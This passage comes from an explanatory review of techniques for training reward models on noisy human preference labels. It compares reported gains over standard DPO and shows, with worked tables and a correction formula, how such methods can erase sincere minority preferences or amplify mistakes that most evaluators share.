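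When Pan and colleagues used the reward models to train policies, SelectiveRM made Qwen2.5 somewhat better at refusing harmful requests than standard training did. DeepSeek-V3 judged the answers, and the safety score rose from 0.727 to 0.745 on one benchmark and from 0.217 to 0.268 on another.

These experiments don't show how well the method would handle real mistakes in human comparisons. Pan and colleagues didn't test it on the two datasets they describe as the most corrupt, Anthropic's and SHP.

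### How much the methods gain on human labels

The table compares standard DPO with each of the three methods that have results on human labels with no added flips. The figures in different rows aren't comparable, because the researchers measured success differently.

| Method | Human labels | Standard DPO | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected loss (Chowdhury and colleagues) | Anthropic | 45.8 | 51.2 |
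| Adjustment for each comparison (Bukharin and colleagues) | Anthropic | 59.9 | 64.1 |
| Adjustment for each comparison (Bukharin and colleagues) | Reddit summaries | 57.7 | 62.1 |
| Reliability estimates (Huang and colleagues) | MultiPref | 35.6 | 38.3 |
| Reliability estimates (Huang and colleagues) | HelpSteer2 | 28.8 | 31.8 |

All five gains are between about 3 and 5 points, far smaller than the best results with artificial flips. We would expect this if human labels contain fewer random mistakes than these tests add, or if many of their mistakes aren't random. Researchers who developed the methods ran all of these tests, using models with at most 8 billion parameters and having language models judge the results. None of the three papers compares its method with either of the other two, so it's unclear which a developer should prefer. Huang and colleagues suggest that larger models may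 resist noise better, but expect systematic conflicts between evaluators to still affect them.

### Sincere minorities and shared mistakes

The methods that use only the labels rely on mistakes looking unusual. They can therefore treat a sincere but uncommon preference as a mistake, and they can miss a mistake that most evaluators make.

Suppose evaluators make no mistakes, and 80% of them prefer answer A while 20% prefer B. A developer who wrongly believes that 16% of labels are mistakes will exaggerate A's lead. In the holiday itinerary example, B contains a crucial warning about a passport, but 60% of evaluators overlook it and choose A. The same methods will strengthen this wrong preference. The table shows A's lead over B in each case.

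| Training method | 20% sincerely prefer B | 60% overlook B's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Standard loss | 1.39 | 0.41 |
| Corrected loss, assuming 16% errors | 2.77 | 0.61 |
| Leave out the 16% of labels that fit worst | 3.00 | 0.92 |

Reliability estimates can have a similar effect. An evaluator in Malaysia who consistently gives 1963 as the year of independence will seem unreliable if most others say 1957, and will then have less influence on unrelated comparisons too. Huang and colleagues reply that their "true preference" is meant only as a statistical summary of conflicting judgments, not as the single correct answer. That describes the estimate reasonably, but the reward model still learns the summary and loses the minority view.

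Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their method may fail when wrong labels systematically resemble a real preference, though they present this as a problem with adversaries. Evaluators who skim could produce such a pattern unintentionally. If most evaluators skim and wrongly favour the longer of two similar answers, labels from the few who read carefully will conflict with neighbouring labels, and SelectiveRM will tend to exclude them. Bukharin and colleagues cite the variety of mistakes in their robot experiments as evidence that their method handles more than rare outliers. The simulated evaluator who overweighted the end of each clip made systematic mistakes, and the method improved performance there, but not to the level achieved with clean labels.

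A developer can correct for directional mistakes if their rates are known. In the skimming example, ε<sub>S</sub> was 27% and ε<sub>L</sub> was 5%, with the larger rate favouring longer answers. If the shorter answer wins 39% of the recorded comparisons, its true share is

$$p = \frac{p_{\text{recorded}} - \varepsilon_L}{1 - \varepsilon_S - \varepsilon_L} = \frac{0.39 - 0.05}{1 - 0.27 - 0.05} = 0.5$$

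The two answers are therefore equally good. If the developer instead used the average error rate of 16% in both directions, the formula would give 34%, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected 39%. The developer can't learn from the recorded choices alone that the rates are 27% and 5%, because a real preference for longer answers could produce the same labels. To measure the rates, the developer would need careful judgments of a random sample of pairs in which one answer is longer.
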